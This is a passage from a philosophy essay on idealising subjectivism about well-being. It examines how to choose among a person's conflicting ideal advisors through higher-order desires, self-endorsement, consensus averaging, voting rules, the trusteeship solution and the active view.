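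A defender of Rosati could avoid this by letting the conditions vary from person to person, so that Martha and Maud each answer to the conditions they themselves accept. Hawkins would object that the conditions Maud accepts may not reveal what is really good for her. But that matters only if the advisor's authority is evidential. If it is constitutive, the defender can reply that the advisor's verdict determines what is good for Maud, so the advisor cannot miss it.

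The reply is consistent, but it makes Maud very hard to correct. It implies that pleasure cannot be good for her as long as she dismisses every version of herself who would welcome it. Rosati's *Welfare and Rational Fit* draws a distinction that shows what has gone wrong. Something can be "good for" a person in the sense that it is good from her point of view, or in the sense that it contributes to her welfare. A life without pleasure is certainly good from Maud's point of view, but an observer who felt sorry for her would want to know whether it contributes to her welfare.

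### Sarch's rejection of internalism

In *Internalism about a person's good*, Sarch (2010) argues that we should give up internalism altogether. He maintains that Rosati's five arguments for some form of internalism all fail. He agrees with her that two-tier internalism is the best way to formulate the idea, but argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with that version.

Hedonism holds that pleasure is good for everyone, including Maud. Two-tier internalism implies that pleasure is not good for Maud if, when calm, she cares nothing for the verdict of any self who would want it for her. In that case, the two views cannot both be true. The theory that it is good for people to get what they desire conflicts with two-tier internalism in a similar way if Maud craves honey cake but, on calm reflection, would disown every version of herself who approved of the craving.

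Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, makes a parallel argument about reasons. Many philosophers seem to assume that internalism about reasons, the view that a person's reasons must connect with her motivation, favours theories that base welfare on her responses, such as hedonism. Sarch argues that those theories are incompatible with internalism too, so we should reject internalism. He thinks a person's welfare depends partly on her psychological responses and partly on something else, so he could agree that Samia's indifference to writing matters.

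An internalist can reply that the conflict between two-tier internalism and the theories does not show which to reject, and someone who finds Railton's remark about alienation compelling may prefer to give up hedonism. Hawkins thinks philosophers' conflicting intuitions about internalism may be impossible to reconcile. A theorist could also define a person's good by Rosati's two tiers. That theory would automatically satisfy both tiers, but it would still let Maud rule out pleasure.

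The most promising reply is to weaken the constraint so that it applies only to realised good, an option that Hawkins notes Sarch does not consider. Maud sometimes feels pleasure in spite of herself, and when she does, some part of her welcomes it, even if she is also ashamed. Her pleasure then passes Hawkins's test, so hedonism is consistent with internalism. But this reply saves internalism by removing the ideal advisor, so it does not help someone decide which advisor to follow.

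### Whether higher means more authoritative

Maud enjoys a slice of honey cake but wishes that she didn't. Her wish is at a higher level than her enjoyment because it is about that enjoyment. One might think that the higher-level wish represents Maud's own view, since in forming it she judges her appetites.

Harry Frankfurt made this picture influential in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A *first-order* desire is a desire to do or have something, and a *second-order* desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a *second-order volition*. The addict thereby sides with one of his first-order desires and makes it more truly his own, so when the craving wins, he can say that it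 moved him against his will. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so to bring them into a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The addict who had two conflicting desires now has three, and Frankfurt needs to explain why the third should settle the matter. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires prevailed, and he would then be a wanton one level up. If he needs a third-order desire to endorse the second-order one, the regress returns.

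Watson himself thinks that a person's values represent her own standpoint because they are judgements about what is worth doing. These judgements are usually about actions, not desires. When Judith thinks about the convent, she asks whether life there would be good. She seldom asks which of her desires she would like to act on. This explains the authority of her judgement without appealing to levels, but an idealising subjectivist cannot simply adopt it. If Judith's judgement matters because it is about what is good, we still need to know what makes it correct, and her ideal advisor was meant to explain that.

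Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no question about them remains. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could check the answer, then check the check, and so on endlessly, but stopping is not arbitrary once he is confident that further checks would give the same total. Similarly, a person is wholehearted about a desire when she commits to it without reservation, believing that further accurate reflection would not change her mind.

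The comparison helps less than it seems to, because a sum has a correct total whatever anyone thinks it is. If Maud's commitments are what make her values correct, her reflection has no independent answer to match, so her confidence can only be a prediction that she will go on thinking as she does now.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt relied less on such predictions. He argued that a wholehearted person is satisfied with her desires in that she has no inclination to change them. This satisfaction is not a further desire or a verdict, so nothing at a higher level has to endorse it, and the series ends. But a severely depressed man may also have no inclination to change anything, simply because he has no energy. Frankfurt answers that the satisfaction must come from the person's understanding of her own state of mind. Rosati's exclusion of clinical depression would have a similar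 effect, and the two accounts fit together well, since a person could be wholehearted under ordinary optimal conditions.

Even so, wholeheartedness will rarely settle the choice between advisors. The eco-terrorist is as wholehearted as anyone could be, and probably more so than the biologist, who misses her friends. Greenie is torn, or she would not need a meta-advisor. Maud may be wholehearted about avoiding pleasure even while she eats the cake, because Frankfurt allows a wholehearted person to have contrary desires so long as she is fully against them. But he was asking which desires are truly a person's own, and a desire could be entirely Maud's own and still be bad for her.

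Rosati gives calm Greenie a special position because Greenie can actually be her, and because calm Greenie is free of some familiar causes of bad decisions. These are better credentials than being at a higher level, and since Rosati does not rely on level, Watson's objection does not directly refute her second tier. But calm Greenie still contributes only her caring, and another calm Greenie may care about something else.

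### Yudkowsky's extrapolation clause

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes a second level in its proposal for what a very powerful AI system should aim at. The system should act on what people would wish if, among other things, they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Their wishes should also be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". This clause makes the method of idealisation depend on people's own wishes about it, but doesn't specify whether those are the wishes they have now or the wishes their extrapolated selves would have. Most people have never thought about the question, and those who have disagree. If the wishes of their extrapolated selves count instead, someone must pick a method of extrapolation before anyone can find out which method those selves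 would prefer. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an initial procedure, which its own results could then replace. But the initial procedure might be self-endorsing, like Judith's prayerful and detached advisors.

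## Letting the advisors rate one another or vote

Every proposal so far has placed a single judge above the advisors, either a further advisor or Greenie herself on a calm day. But the advisors also have opinions about one another, and if those opinions could settle whom Greenie should follow, she would not need such a judge.

### Advisors who choose themselves

We could ask each advisor which way of idealising Greenie produces the person she should follow. Write c(i) for the idealisation that Greenie would choose if she had undergone idealisation i. Then:

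*Idealisation i is self-endorsing if and only if c(i) = i.*

Mathematicians call such an i a *fixed point* of c, meaning an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, 1 is a fixed point of squaring because 1 squared is 1.

If exactly one idealisation were a fixed point, the regress would seem to end there, since asking the winner to choose again would give the same answer. With two idealisations, calm and compassionate, there are four possibilities. Each Greenie might choose herself, which gives two fixed points, or each might choose the other, which gives none. In the remaining two cases, both choose calm or both choose compassion, so with two candidates there is a single fixed point only when the advisors already agree.

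With three candidates, there can be a single fixed point, meaning only one advisor who chooses herself, even when the three disagree. Calm Greenie might choose herself while the compassionate one and the solitary thinker choose each other. But it would be strange to give calm Greenie authority over the other two just because each of them chose someone else.

The test is also too easy to pass, because a brainwashed Greenie can endorse brainwashing as sincerely as calm Greenie endorses being calm. A cult could give Greenie drugs and play her recordings until she cares only about how many lighthouses there are in the world. She would probably be grateful, because she would think that without the treatment she would have wasted her life on wetlands. Once she had the new goal, she could see that the treatment was a good way to produce someone who pursues it.

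Self-endorsement also cannot settle whether the novel that turns generous readers into egoists enlightens or brainwashes them, because those who read it and those who avoid it will probably both be glad of their choice.

The test does exclude some candidates. A man made ruthless by ten years of war may hate what happened to him and want nobody to consult the person he has become. So the test may still be a reasonable minimum requirement.

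### Lewis on immodest methods

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), examined a similar requirement for ways of learning from evidence. An *inductive method* is a rule that fixes how strongly to believe a hypothesis given the evidence. We want to use the most accurate method, but we need an inductive method to estimate how accurate each one is. Lewis compares this to choosing between consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines, where a shopper has to know which magazine to trust before she can tell which ranking to believe.

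Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He agrees that this alone is a poor reason to trust it. In an example he borrows from S. F. Barker, a fortune-teller checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it, and she sees the answer "Yes".

But Lewis thinks we have good reason to drop a method that is *not* immodest. If a magazine rates itself unacceptable and its rival a best buy, a reader who trusts it ought to cancel her subscription and buy the rival. He concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust, though not sufficient.

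How much this requirement helps depends on how many methods meet it. Lewis tested it on a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described, which differ only in how much weight they give the observed sample. Each method adds to the real sample an imaginary one of λ things, divided equally among the possible kinds. The probability that the next thing will be of a given kind is that kind's share of the combined sample. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls and the first one drawn is red. If λ is 2, the imaginary sample contains one ball of each colour, so two of the three balls in the combined sample are red, and the probability that the next ball will be red is two-thirds. If λ is 0, there is no imaginary sample, so the probability is 1.

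Lewis measured accuracy, as Carnap had, by the average squared error in estimating how common each kind is. He proved that, by this measure, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any given sample. When the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, that method is the one with λ equal to 0, which after a single ball gives probability 1 to the next ball being of the same kind. Lewis blamed the measure of accuracy for this result and kept the requirement that a method be immodest.

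Stephen Spielman's remedy, reported in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (Lewis 1974), was that an estimate of accuracy should ignore how well a method would do in circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. Spielman proved that with this change, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence. This sensible-looking adjustment to the measure of accuracy therefore lets all of them pass a test that only one could pass before.

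Lewis's argument also applies to ideal advisors with evidential authority. If Greenie trusts the banker's judgement, and the banker judges the biologist to be more accurate, Greenie should follow the biologist instead. A constitutive advisor can't be more or less accurate, and she might recommend somebody else without being defective. Railton's fully informed advisor may know that Greenie is forgetful and easily discouraged, and so want her to follow the simpler advice of a self who is merely calm. This is a problem only if the calm self tells Greenie to follow the fully informed one, because then neither decides anything.

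Even where the requirement is reasonable, it leaves too many candidates. Judith's prayerful and detached advisors both meet it, and so does the Greenie who counts lighthouses.

### Averaging until they agree

Each advisor could also say how far she trusts the others. Suppose Greenie has decided to keep her house and give the nature reserve some of her savings. The biologist thinks she should give £90,000 and the banker £30,000. Each advisor divides a total weight of 1 between the two of them, according to how much she respects their judgement. The biologist gives herself 0.8 and the banker 0.2. The banker gives the biologist 0.4 and herself 0.6. Each then replaces her figure with a weighted average of both:

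- Biologist: 0.8 × £90,000 + 0.2 × £30,000 = £78,000
- Banker: 0.4 × £90,000 + 0.6 × £30,000 = £54,000

They still disagree, so they average again with the same weights and reach £73,200 and £63,600. The gap between their figures has gone from £60,000 to £24,000 to £9,600. Each round reduces it to two fifths of its previous size, and both figures approach £70,000, which is the average of the original figures with a weight of two thirds on the biologist's and one third on the banker's.

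These final weights are also a fixed point, because another round leaves them unchanged. The biologist's share would be 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, which is 2/3 again. But both advisors' ratings together determine this fixed point, and it does not depend on either of them ranking herself first.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed this model for groups of experts. Lehrer and Wagner (1981), in *Convergence to Consensus*, describe consensus in its basic form as the limit of the powers of the matrix that records everyone's weights. Wagner (1978), in *Consensus through respect*, contrasts the approach with French's earlier description of real groups, which used a "power matrix" to measure how strongly each person could influence the others, who might be unaware of that influence or resent it. In Lehrer and Wagner's model, people grant the weights knowingly and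 only out of respect for expertise.

The figures do not always converge. If each advisor gives herself all the weight, they stay at £90,000 and £30,000. If each gives all the weight to the other, they swap figures in every round. A larger group can also split into camps that give each other no weight, as the conservationist and the eco-terrorist probably would. Lehrer notes in *Consensus in art and science* that convergence depended on connectedness among the members. The theory of Markov chains, which studies processes that repeat the same weighted step, gives the exact condition. The advisors will agree, whatever figures they start from, if and only if after some number of rounds at least one advisor's original figure influences everyone's current figure.

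One influential advisor is enough to bring about agreement, with the unwelcome result that advisors can gain influence by listening less. When there are two advisors, the biologist's final share is the weight the banker gives her, divided by the sum of the weights they give each other. Here that is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. If the banker becomes more stubborn and gives the biologist only 0.1, the biologist's share falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or one third, and the banker's share doubles. If the biologist is instead paired with the eco-terrorist, and she gives him a weight of 0.01 while he gives her none, their figures will converge on his.

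Supporters of the model can say that an advisor who refuses to average is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which does seem dogmatic if she admits that the others are competent. But this is at most a reason to average once. After the first round, each advisor has taken the others' opinions into account, and further rounds mostly favour whoever changes her opinion least. A fully informed advisor may not have a reason for even the first round, since she knew from the start what the others thought and why.

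The result also depends on which kind of average we use. If we raise each figure to the power of its weight and multiply the results, we get a weighted geometric average. With the same final weights, Greenie would then give about £62,400 instead of £70,000. Averaging also can't settle some of her choices, such as whether to become a marine biologist, because they have no middle value.

In one respect the model suits disagreements about value better than disagreements about fact, because constitutive advisors cannot agree on an answer that is wrong by some independent standard. Experts who agree about next year's rainfall may all be wrong, and averaging their estimates need not bring them closer to the truth. But if no independent standard settles what Greenie should give, it is hard to say what expertise the weights measure. They might reflect goodwill, or how much the advisors think they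 have in common. Greenie would then need a reason to care about a figure that depends on how generous her advisors are to each other.

### Whether higher-level doubts shrink

Repeated averaging can also represent the regress of advisors. We can take the weights in the first round to be the advisors' ratings of one another as judges of the donation, the weights in the second to be their ratings of one another as judges of judges, and so on. Lehrer and Wagner's elementary model assumes that each person's skill is the same at every level, so it uses the same weights in every round. Their extended model drops this assumption.

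If the weights can change from round to round, the advisors may never agree, even if they always give each other some weight. Suppose the biologist and the banker each give the other a quarter of the weight in the first round, a sixteenth in the second, a sixty-fourth in the third, and so on. The gap between their figures falls from £60,000 to £30,000 and then to £26,250, but it never falls below £25,000, because the weight they give each other shrinks too quickly.

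The convergence proof discussed with Tarsney's regress of norms works similarly. Suppose a woman who is unsure how cautious to be is considering a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. She gives half her credence to a rule that values the gamble at its expected value, 1/2, and half to a more cautious rule that averages the expected value and the worst possible value, giving 1/4.

She now has two valuations and doesn't know how to combine them, so she applies the same two rules to them. The expected value of 1/2 and 1/4 is 3/8. The cautious rule averages 3/8 with the worse valuation, 1/4, which gives 5/16. At the next level she gets 11/32 and 21/64. The valuations converge on 1/3 from either side, so the gamble is exactly as good for her as a certain 1/3. She couldn't have learned this by working through any finite number of levels, because at every level one rule values the gamble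 above 1/3 and the other below it.

The proof shows that valuations always converge like this under certain conditions. The woman must be considering a finite number of rules, and each must give a verdict on every case, on a scale where the sizes of differences mean something. Small changes in the valuations a rule starts from must make only small changes in its verdict. She must also consider the same rules at every level. Most importantly, each rule must compromise, meaning that its verdict falls strictly between the lowest and highest valuations below it whenever those differ. A second version of the proof drops the requirements about small changes and about using the same rules, but it needs levels that continue beyond all the finite ones.

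Uncompromising rules cause the same trouble as the eco-terrorist. Suppose the woman is 99 per cent confident in expected value and 1 per cent confident in a rule that values everything at its worst possible outcome. A different gamble has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. At the first level, the gamble is worth 0.99 by expected value and 0 by the pessimistic rule. Each further level multiplies the higher figure by 0.99, so it approaches 0. After 917 levels it is below 0.0001, and she should prefer a certain 0.0001 to the gamble because of a rule that she almost entirely rejects. If she also gives some credence to a rule that values everything at its best possible outcome, the valuations never converge.

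So an endless regress can have a definite answer, though critics of such regresses often don't allow for this. But the woman gets that answer only by committing herself to compromise at every level, and she doesn't put this commitment through the process. Tarsney's argument that some norm must bind people whatever they believe suggests that we should expect this. Greenie would need a similar commitment before she could use the proof to combine her advisors, and the eco-terrorist would reject that commitment.

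### Giving each advisor a vote

Voting doesn't require the advisors to respect one another, or even to change their minds. Under the proposed *democratic solution*, each of Greenie's ideal selves has one vote, and she should do whatever wins their imaginary election. Unlike a unanimity requirement, this doesn't let one eccentric advisor block everyone else. It may also keep Greenie away from bombs, since the more extreme advisors might cancel one another out and leave a moderate result.

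The result depends on the voting rule, however. Suppose nine advisors rank three careers for Greenie as follows:

| Number of advisors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Banking | Climate science | Conservation |
| 3 | Climate science | Conservation | Banking |
| 2 | Conservation | Climate science | Banking |

Under *plurality rule*, the option with the most first places wins, so Greenie should become a banker. But five of the nine advisors think banking is the worst of the three options. The *Borda count* uses the whole ranking. With three options, it gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Climate science wins with 12 points, ahead of banking with 8 and conservation with 7.

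The Borda count seems fairer here, and because the election is imaginary, computing it for a large number of advisors is no problem. But it can give odd results. Suppose three of Greenie's five advisors rank banking first, climate science second and conservation third, while the other two rank climate science first, conservation second and banking third. Climate science wins by 7 points to banking's 6, although most of the advisors put banking first. If we take conservation off the ballot, banking wins by 3 points to 2, so which of these two careers Greenie should pursue depends on whether the ballot includes a third that nobody ranks first.

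We can also use the rankings to compare the options in pairs. Among the original nine advisors, climate science beats banking by five votes to four and conservation by seven to two. We can arrange the three careers in a line, from banking through climate science to conservation, so that each advisor likes a career less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The *median voter theorem* says that in such cases the favourite of the middle voter wins every head-to-head contest. Here the middle voter is the fifth advisor along the line, whose favourite is climate science.

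This gives some support to the hope for a moderate result, but Greenie's options may not form a line. The biologist ranks research first, investing second and bombing last, while the eco-terrorist prefers bombing, then research, then investing. Suppose the banker puts investing first and research last, because she thinks research achieves less than bombing. Then research beats investing by two votes to one, investing beats bombing, and bombing beats research. The Borda count doesn't help, since each option gets 3 points. Condorcet discovered cycles of this kind in the eighteenth century.

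Kenneth Arrow later proved more generally that when a group chooses among at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how the voters rank those two, and not let one voter decide everything. The Borda count breaks the second condition, as the example of the five advisors showed. Breaking the third would bring back a single top advisor. A theorist can escape Arrow's result by also counting how strongly the advisors feel, but then she has to measure the eco-terrorist's zeal and the biologist's quiet preference on the same scale.

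### Who gets a vote

Even if we settle on the Borda count, we still need to know how many advisors there are. If nine advisors rank banking first instead of four, and the other five keep their rankings, banking beats climate science by 18 points to 17. With eight, the two tie at 16.

It is much less clear how to count hypothetical people than voters in a national election. If an advisor could live five lives in any of 120 orders, we could count 120 voters, or count all those who end up with the same ranking as one. If we allow one vote for each ranking in the table, climate science gets 4 points, conservation 3 and banking 2, so banking comes last however many advisors favour it.

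There may be infinitely many advisors, since a person could be compassionate to any degree. We couldn't count their votes, but we might ask what proportion of the advisors favour banking. The answer would depend on how we measured differences in compassion. A scale that spread out the coldest advisors would give them a larger share of the vote than one that squeezed them together.

Whether extreme advisors cancel out depends on the same decision. If Greenie's values support one peaceful life and twenty varieties of terrorism, the moderate choice among her advisors may still be an act of terrorism. We could correct this by giving some advisors fewer votes, but then we would be ranking the advisors again.

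### Voting on the voting rule

The advisors could try to choose the voting rule themselves. Assume that each prefers whichever rule gets Greenie the career that the advisor favours. For the original nine, plurality rule leads to banking and the Borda count to climate science, so four advisors want plurality rule and five want the Borda count. With only two options on the ballot, the one that most voters prefer wins under both rules. The Borda count therefore wins whichever rule we use for this vote, and the regress stops after one step.

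The Borda count has no general advantage in such votes. Among the five advisors whose result depended on conservation, three prefer banking, which is the outcome under plurality rule, so the five would choose plurality rule whether they voted by plurality or by Borda count.

We can also restart the regress by giving the original nine advisors a third rule to choose from, which lets one of the two conservation enthusiasts decide alone. The three rules lead to three different careers, so every advisor ranks the rules exactly as she ranks the careers. If the advisors choose a rule by plurality, plurality rule wins, and if they use the Borda count, the Borda count wins. If the enthusiast decides, she chooses the rule that lets her decide alone. All three rules are therefore self-endorsing, and a vote at the next level would only repeat this one.

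The rule of picking whichever option wins all its head-to-head contests does better. When such an option exists, a majority prefers it to any other option a rival rule would pick, and therefore prefers the head-to-head rule to that rival. So the head-to-head rule always wins when it is used to choose among these rules. This does limit the regress, and the median voter theorem describes one large class of cases in which such an option exists. But the argument persuades only someone who already thinks that head-to-head majorities should decide. A supporter of plurality rule can point out that her rule also won when the nine advisors used it to choose among three rules. And when majority preferences form a cycle, the head-to-head rule picks no winner.

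So both the voting rule and the list of voters need a justification. In politics, we defend a voting rule by saying that it treats people fairly or is hard to manipulate. Neither defence applies here, because Greenie can't treat her imaginary advisors unfairly and nobody will try to manipulate their vote. If the advisors are evidential, we can prefer the rule that most often finds the right answer. If they are constitutive, the theorist has to explain why one way of counting imaginary votes makes a career good for Greenie and another doesn't.

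### A majority with incompatible reasons

Even a perfect voting rule might leave Greenie unmoved by the result. Suppose a proposal that she buy a cabin in a forest wins easily. The conservationist wants her to study beetles there, the banker expects the land to rise in value, and the eco-terrorist needs somewhere to keep explosives. No single plan for Greenie's life contains all these reasons for buying the cabin. If she heard the result and felt no wish to buy it, she would not seem irrational.

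Greenie also has no realistic way to learn the result, but the same is true of what Railton's single advisor would advise. The lack of motivation is more damaging, because many people accept idealising subjectivism to keep a person's good connected with what could move her. They may prefer to let Greenie look over the advisors and decide for herself which one to trust.

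## Letting the actual self choose

Greenie has to live with the decision about her house, even though she may be badly informed and have conflicting wishes. A recent proposal, the *trusteeship solution*, ends the series of advisors by letting her pick one of her ideal selves, with no further advisor to review her choice. Rosati's two-tier internalism also gives the ordinary person a say, but only as a condition that an idealised self's wishes have to meet. On the trusteeship solution, Greenie's choice is enough to settle which ideal self's wishes count.

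### The trusteeship solution

The proposal comes to this:

*A should do what ideal self S would want her to do, where S is the ideal self that A would choose to be if she were aware of all her ideal selves.*

Before Greenie chooses, idealisation removes whatever she wants only through ignorance or bad reasoning, such as a drink from the petrol bottle, or a career as a famous athlete that she would find dull and frightening. It also adds lives she has never considered. This leaves her with several advisors, including the biologist, the banker and the eco-terrorist, each with a consistent outlook and a plan for her life.

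We then imagine that the actual Greenie, with her present values and confusion, can look over all these selves. None of them has authority over her yet, because they are all equally well informed and consistent. She picks the one she would most like to be.

From then on, the self she picked decides what she has reason to do. If she picked the biologist, and the biologist wants her to sell the house, she has reason to sell it even if the idea appals her. The proposal takes its name from political theory, which contrasts a delegate, who votes as her constituents instruct, with a trustee, who uses her own judgement about their interests. A delegate, who would only repeat the wishes that needed correcting, would be no use to Greenie.

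Greenie chooses a whole person rather than a single act, which can change the result. Selling the house may look mad on a list of things she could do next month, but better as part of the life of a woman who moves to the edge of the reserve and spends thirty years studying its birds. She may still object to one act so strongly that she rejects every self who would recommend it.

People do something similar when they adopt a role model, or turn down a promotion because they dislike the person they would have to become to succeed in it. The proposal therefore has an advantage over an imaginary election, because Greenie can actually ask herself what sort of person she wants to be. Her answer may differ from the choice she would make if she could see all the candidates, so she can still be wrong about her reasons.

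### Ignorance, arbitrariness and familiarity

Letting the actual self make the final choice seems perverse, because her ignorance and muddled thinking were the reason for idealising. Defenders reply that she can choose among her ideal selves despite these flaws, because idealisation has already served its purpose. Theorists introduced it to stop false beliefs and bad reasoning from determining what people have reason to do. They did not introduce it to select one ideal self from many, because most of them assumed there would be only one.

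This answers the worry about petrol, but Greenie's muddle can affect her choice in other ways. She might pass over the banker because he reminds her of a cousin she envies. Defenders can say that this does no harm, since the self she picks instead is just as ideal. But once Greenie had calmed down, she might well call her choice a mistake, and idealising subjectivism was attractive partly because it let us agree with people who call their own choices mistakes.

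Her choice may also seem arbitrary. If nothing makes the biologist a better self than the banker, she could apparently toss a coin. Defenders answer that when every option is rationally permissible, the decision is up to her, and that making it herself gives her ownership of her life. An advisor she has picked is also less like a stranger giving orders. Defenders admit that a few people might dislike all of their ideal selves, but think that even those people are better off with a choice than without one.

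Greenie's choice differs from a coin toss if one candidate appeals to her more than the rest, because the result of a toss doesn't depend on what appeals to her. But she may like the biologist and the climate scientist equally. The trusteeship solution settles her reasons only if there is a definite answer about whom she would choose, and its defenders accept this.

Another worry is that people tend to prefer what they know. If Greenie would always pick the self most like her, the proposal would reintroduce closeness to the actual self as a tie-breaker. The reply is that some people would choose a familiar self and others would not. In an example from the proposal's own defence, Greenie looks at the eco-terrorist and realises with a thrill that this is what she has been searching for all along. The example shows that the choice need not be conservative, but it also implies that if Greenie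 felt that thrill, she would have reason to blow up power stations.

### Changing advisors halfway

Suppose that at time t1 Greenie has two ideal selves, A1 and B1, and chooses A1. Soon afterwards, at t2, she starts doing what B1 recommended. It is hard to see what she has done wrong, since B1 was ideal too. But if she may follow either of them whenever she likes, choosing A1 did not settle whose advice she should follow.

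Defenders reply that B1 is an idealised version of Greenie as she was at t1. By t2 she has committed herself to A1's plan and perhaps paid for a course in marine biology, and her ideal selves at t2 take this into account. One of them, B2, may resemble B1 and still recommend banking despite the broken commitment and wasted fees. If so, Greenie can follow B2 without error. But if all her ideal selves at t2 want her to finish the course, she makes a mistake by following B1, who is no longer one of them.

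This is convincing if Greenie has really enrolled, but the choice that fixes her reasons is hypothetical. She never meets A1 or B1, and a choice she *would* have made costs her no fees and breaks no commitment. Defenders could answer more simply that her reasons at t2 depend on whom she would choose at t2. She is making a mistake if she would still choose the biologist but drifts into banking because the hours are better, whereas her reasons have changed if she would now choose the banker. This leaves room for error, but it also means her reasons for a life's work could change as often as her tastes.

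### Whether the choice is itself an idealisation

Defenders of the trusteeship solution concede that nobody could be aware of all her ideal selves, so we need to know how much the imagined Greenie understands about them. If she only read a short description of each, she could remain much as she is, but she would be choosing between lives she hardly understands. If she understood the lives well enough to feel what is attractive about each, she would face Rosati's problem of combining sensibilities that exclude one another. She would also know far more than the actual Greenie, and would look very much like a meta-advisor.

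A defender can say that she differs from a meta-advisor because she learns about the candidates but keeps Greenie's present values. She would then be less idealised than Railton's advisor, and Greenie could more easily recognise the choice as her own. But learning about unfamiliar lives often changes what people value, as a first taste of pineapple can change what they want to eat. If we stipulate that Greenie vividly imagines thirty years on a remote island without any change in her values, we are no longer describing how she would actually respond.

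If her values can change as she looks, the order in which she meets the candidates may matter, as it did with Campbell's ice creams. She might also choose differently the morning after a quarrel with her boss. A theorist could specify that she is rested and meets the candidates in random order, or that she meets them several times. Each specification gives a slightly different chooser, and we would need a reason to prefer one. The trusteeship solution reduces the idealisation at the top but does not remove it.

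### Refusing an ideal self

A more radical view, the *active* view, drops the hypothetical choice. On this view, what Greenie would want or choose in other circumstances is just another fact about her, and no hypothetical self has authority over her unless she actually decides to defer to it. She can still be wrong about how to get what she wants, as the man with the petrol was. Beyond that, her ideal selves are possible advisors, and she can give each as much weight as she likes.

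One argument for the active view concerns an agent who is already in the ideal conditions. Suppose the rule is that Greenie should do whatever she would do if she had full information, and she now has it. She is deciding whether to sell the house. The right choice under the rule is the one she makes when fully informed, but she is fully informed and has not yet chosen. Whatever she chooses will be right by the rule, so it cannot help her choose.

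The argument works best against theories that appeal to an ideal self's choices or judgements. It is weaker against Railton, since a fully informed person may find that she wants something without having decided to want it. The argument also shows only that *someone* has to choose without consulting an advisor. We might still prefer that the informed Greenie, who knows more, make that choice.

A man is distressed by the thought that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter novels. He assumes that he would then have to accept Voldemort's values as the truth about what is valuable for him. On the active view, he could reject that self, along with whatever in his character would produce it, even if every sensible way of idealising him led to the same result. On the trusteeship solution, he could reject it only if he had another ideal self to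 choose.

Most of us are on this man's side, which makes the active view attractive. But a cruel man might learn that full information and calm reflection would make him gentle, find that gentle self contemptible, and refuse to defer to it. On the active view, he is as free to do this as the first man was to reject Voldemort, and he need not be making any mistake. Accepting the active view therefore means giving up two ways of saying that he is wrong. Someone who believes in independent values can say that the first man was right to refuse and the cruel man was not. An idealising subjectivist of the usual kind can at least say that the cruel man is wrong by his own informed standards.

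Advisors can still be useful on this view. We can imagine a ghostly version of Greenie who can travel anywhere in space and time and replay events with one thing changed. The ghost has endless patience but is no cleverer than Greenie. If it told her not to sell the house, she would probably listen. But if the ghost copied itself, redesigned its own mind and founded a civilisation of ghosts, their recommendations might gradually become so strange that Greenie could no longer tell whether they had become wiser or gone wrong. On the active view, there need not be a fact about the point at which she should stop trusting them, so she has to decide this too.

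How much she should defer may also depend on how settled her values are. She has little to lose by asking the ghosts if she has no idea how to weigh wildlife against human welfare, but if she is sure that animal suffering matters, she could lose what she most wants to protect by deferring to them. The ghosts also think in conditions where nobody is ill, poor or short of time. That helps them think clearly, but they may lose the sense of urgency that led Greenie to care about the environment.

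### The trouble with present attitudes

A subjectivist might hope to avoid all this by letting Greenie's present attitudes define the correct way to idealise her. For example, if she thinks people should reflect calmly, her calm self has authority. The case for the active view includes several objections to this proposal.

Greenie's attitudes to methods of reflection may conflict as much as her other attitudes do. She may trust calm reflection and also believe that people see suffering clearly only when it upsets them. If we pressed her to choose between these, her answer might depend on the weather or on what she had been reading.

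The proposal would also mean that her preferred method could not be wrong. Suppose she learns that years of calm reflection would end her love for her friends. She would probably treat this as a reason to doubt calm reflection, but she could not be right to doubt it if her preference for it had already settled the matter. Similarly, a man might favour a method that fixed his opinions at the start and excluded all later evidence, and most idealising subjectivists would want to say he was making a mistake.

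It is also unclear why attitudes about methods should have priority over other attitudes. A woman might spitefully want a colleague to fail but wish she didn't want this. Theorists usually assume that her ideal self would keep the wish and lose the spite. That outcome is nicer, but both attitudes are desires, so Watson's complaint about Frankfurt's higher-order volitions applies here too.

The trusteeship solution largely avoids this last objection, because Greenie can choose an ideal self for any reason that appeals to her, including her love of sea air. The other two objections still apply, since her attitudes may not determine a choice, and if they do, there is no standard by which that choice could be wrong.

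Defenders of the active view can accept both points. They can say that Greenie settles the conflict by choosing, and that her choice need not match a correct answer. This is consistent, but it doesn't fit well with what such choices are like. Someone about to give up one life for another usually hopes that she isn't making a terrible mistake, and this is more than a hope that she won't regret it.

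### Commitment and the toss of a coin

If no standard guides Greenie's choice, we need to know how it differs from tossing a coin. Ruth Chang's *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* gives an answer that does not rely on ideal advisors. In her example, a person choosing between careers as a philosopher and as a trapeze artist has investigated both thoroughly and is practically certain that her reasons favour neither. Someone in the same position about having chicken pie or roast squab for dinner can just pick one. But people keep deliberating about careers even when they have no more reasons to discover, and this seems reasonable.

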